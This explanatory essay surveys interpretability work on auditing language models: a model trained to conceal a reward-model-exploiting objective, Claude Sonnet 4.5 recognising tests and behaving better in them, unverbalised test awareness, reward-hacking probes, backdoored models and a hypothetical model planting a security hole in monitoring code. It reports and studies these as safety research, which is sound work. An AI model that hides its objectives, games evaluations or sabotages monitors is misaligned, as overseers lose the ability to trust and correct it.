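*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes games as a rare case in which machine discoveries have changed how people solve problems. It suggests that this requires a strategy that people would not normally find but can learn, recognise as better and pass on. Chess and Go make this easy, because a program can supply any number of examples and a player who uses a better strategy wins more games.

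Most sciences have no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of Huckins's work. A grandmaster can also win with a move they cannot explain, but scientists would be unlikely to settle for an intuition that they could not explain to their colleagues. A physicist with only a feeling for the right equation would have little to publish.

Part of the method could still work for I87, the unexplained feature of abdominal scans. Researchers could show radiologists scans in which the feature is strong and scans in which it is weak, ask them to sort new ones, and check their answers against the network's activations. If the radiologists succeeded, they could look for the pattern without the network, even before anyone had a name for it. But they would have learned to predict an activation, and it could take years of following patients to find out whether recognising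 the pattern helps diagnose disease.

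## How AI developers use partial understanding to find faults

Before companies release a large language model, they mainly need to know whether it has a serious fault. They seldom need to learn as much from the model as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, and a rough idea of what its activations represent may be enough. Researchers have tested how well such partial understanding reveals faults, partly by using models in which they had deliberately planted them.

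### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find out what it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The language model was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

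Anyone who asked this model for enough recipes might notice that it adds chocolate to them. It is harder to discover that the model adds chocolate and leaves out medical advice because it represents both as ways to exploit a reward model's errors. Auditors succeeded only if they found this shared cause.

Access to the training data made the biggest difference in the early audits, because people who can search the data may come across the invented study, while those who can only talk to the model have to guess what connects its habits. In July 2025 Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an AI agent had also uncovered the hidden objective. The agent's sparse autoencoder helped only if it had been trained on the same documents as the model, and the agent failed when the autoencoder had been trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore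 worry that the autoencoder served mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. If so, the early audits are weak evidence that people can find a hidden objective by interpreting a network's activations.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool compresses an activation vector h and then rebuilds it, but it compresses the vector into a short text instead of a list of features. It consists of two copies of the language model. One copy, V, writes the text, and the other, R, rebuilds the vector from the text alone:

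text = V(h)
ĥ = R(text)
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the text leaves out something important, R cannot rebuild it, so training favours texts that cover what the activations contain. The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They also tested whether V had developed a private code by paraphrasing its descriptions or translating them into French. This made R only slightly less accurate, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

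AI agents with this translator could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and translated the activations behind the answer. The translation described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits, and it did not reliably help the agents find the objective.

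This is better evidence that interpreting activations can reveal a hidden cause. The translator began as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited what that model had learned from the invented documents, though its own training did not include them. A company can make such a copy of any model it owns. But the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Translations from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would probably have missed the cause. The translator also did little to help agents find more of the 47 habits.

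Sometimes the agents did not need to interpret anything. When they could search only data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did worse with data from all stages because they expected the fault to come from later stages and mostly searched the data from those stages.

Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The hidden-objective model first learned about reward models from documents, which may have made its objective easier to find than a fault that arises by accident.

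### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In 2025 Anthropic had to deal with a problem that had arisen unintentionally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the company's existing tests, an unexpected improvement. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the tests no longer measured what they were supposed to, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well in them.

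A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic suppressed this recognition with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it is running. They recorded the activations for a prompt that told the model it was in a test and for one that told it that it was talking to a real user, then took the difference. With three invented neurons:

told it is a test: (0.7, 0.1, 0.4)
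told it is a real user: (0.1, 0.1, 0.5)
difference: (0.6, 0, −0.1)

If the activations during a safety test are (0.8, 0.7, 0.3), subtracting the difference gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.4). This removes much of what distinguishes a test and leaves the second neuron unchanged. When Lindsey's team did the same in the real model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

The researchers did not need to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests or how this changed its behaviour. One pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But the researchers already suspected that the model was recognising tests, and they could describe that suspicion in a sentence, which the method would not have helped them think of.

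The figure of 8% is also uncertain. The vector suppressed the recognition only partly, so the rate without any recognition might be higher. But subtracting a vector can also disturb a model in other ways, which might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The DeepMind team considers ruling this out a core difficulty. Comparing the vector with a random one helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number while its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated activations, turned the edited text back into a vector, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect.

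They also used the translator to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each conversation, they translated the activations at 50 random points in the model's replies and counted the conversation if any description referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They counted more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of actual tests, and in seven of those ten sets the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

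Nobody can directly check whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't show how often a model recognises one. In one set of tests, it detected less recognition than the model openly expressed.

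### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The DeepMind team used the Sonnet 4.5 case to explain its change of direction. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead do "pragmatic" interpretability, which means choosing a safety problem and using the simplest method that makes measurable progress on it.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said he had learned little from the team's work on sparse autoencoders in the first half of 2024. The researchers had been making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but they didn't know how much accuracy was enough or what the improvement was good for. They learned more once they tested the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's features to handle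 unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false.

Like Peng and colleagues, Nanda concluded that autoencoders are useful for suggesting unexpected explanations but not for detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, for which probes and steering vectors work better. His team now recommends judging a project by a task with a measurable result, such as finding a test model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that could test the idea.

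The team also had technical reasons to doubt that a complete explanation was achievable. Autoencoders still rebuild activations with substantial errors. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part did. AI agents are harder still to explain because they act over many steps and use outside tools. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". The team was more careful in its post, describing complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several that other researchers may reasonably pursue.

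Nanda thinks shallow methods are not enough for some problems. If a company catches a model putting a security hole into important monitoring code, the model may have been confused or pursuing a goal of its own. The company will need a rigorous explanation before it can decide how to respond, and a steering vector alone would not provide one.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for interpretability to detect most problems in a model by 2027, changed its priorities more gradually. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by explaining their parts and how they interact. The team now focuses on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal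 activity into text is proving tractable.

Developers also have a more urgent need for such tools, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how it reaches an answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Investigators have also had to work out why models did serious things that nobody wanted, such as attacking real computer systems.

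Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. One reason is that the translator's descriptions can contain false claims. For example, its descriptions of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. The descriptions are more often right about general themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be right when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

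A translator that is often wrong can still be very useful in an investigation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the translated activations long before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is like Duede's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it, because the researchers used the translator to find a possible cause and then confirmed it in the training data.

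Another case shows why the second step matters. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and some of the translated activations referred to deception. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone, because these references appeared only at the point where it gave its answer, and a separate analysis traced that answer to a calculation the model had made before it used the tool. Read alone, the translated activations might have suggested a plan to deceive.

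People have less opportunity to check a monitor's results, because it has to sort a huge number of conversations as they happen and nobody investigates the ones it passes. Simple probes are attractive for this work because they need little computing power. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems in which a probe makes the first check for attempts to get harmful answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at a task. In both cases, people chose which fault to look for before they built the probe.

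### Neurons as detectors and in audits

Probes need labelled examples, which developers may not have when a new kind of misuse appears. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could work as detectors without further training. If most neurons are readable, as they argue in the first part, a person or an AI agent can look for one that responds to the harmful subject and treat its activation as a warning.

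In the open models tested, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better, so training one is normally the better choice for a developer who has such examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find behaviour that the extra training had introduced. Some of the test models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular cue is present. Others had been trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and had come to misbehave more widely. An auditor can make this comparison without knowing what the fault is, but needs the original model. The comparison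 also directs attention to what the extra training changed, so it may miss a fault that was already there.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. These models gave fewer right answers on a test of the subject, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the test scores alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

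### Leaving the rest uninterpreted

These developers have in effect adopted a third attitude to opacity, which is to interpret only the parts of a network that might hide a fault. Like others who see opacity as a problem, they want to catch dangerous behaviour, but they no longer require an explanation of the whole network to do so. They also have little reason to study a strange representation that appears harmless, even if it might contain a new scientific idea.

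In the cases so far, developers have needed little understanding to find faults. One direction was enough to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading, and a few rough descriptions led them to the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. But both investigations began with something odd that people had noticed. Developers have no such starting point when a fault causes nothing odd during testing.

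Leaving the rest of a network uninterpreted may be dangerous because developers have to decide which parts might hide a fault before they know what those parts contain. An unforeseen fault is therefore most likely to be in the parts they leave out. For example, nobody would have built a probe for a source tag on horse photographs. The translator is less restricted because it does not start from a chosen concept, but it can describe activations only in words that people already have. Its texts also accounted for only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. The remainder may be mostly noise, or it may include a small but very important signal, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

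Other critics think the pragmatic approach will also slow down research that could make more of a network readable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers have to beat simpler methods at a task, work will survive because it improved the score, whether or not it helped anyone understand more. A reader of the DeepMind team's post commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The team would reply that researchers easily deceive themselves without a test. Its experience with autoencoders supports that, but tasks with measurable results help less in finding faults that nobody has imagined, because someone has to think of the task.

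Nanda calls his approach "not a silver bullet", and developers cannot avoid the danger by interpreting everything, because nobody knows how to do that. They can, however, hide faults in test models and measure how often their audits find them. One of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. But people had already thought of those ten behaviours, so the result is weak evidence of how many unforeseen faults such an audit would catch.
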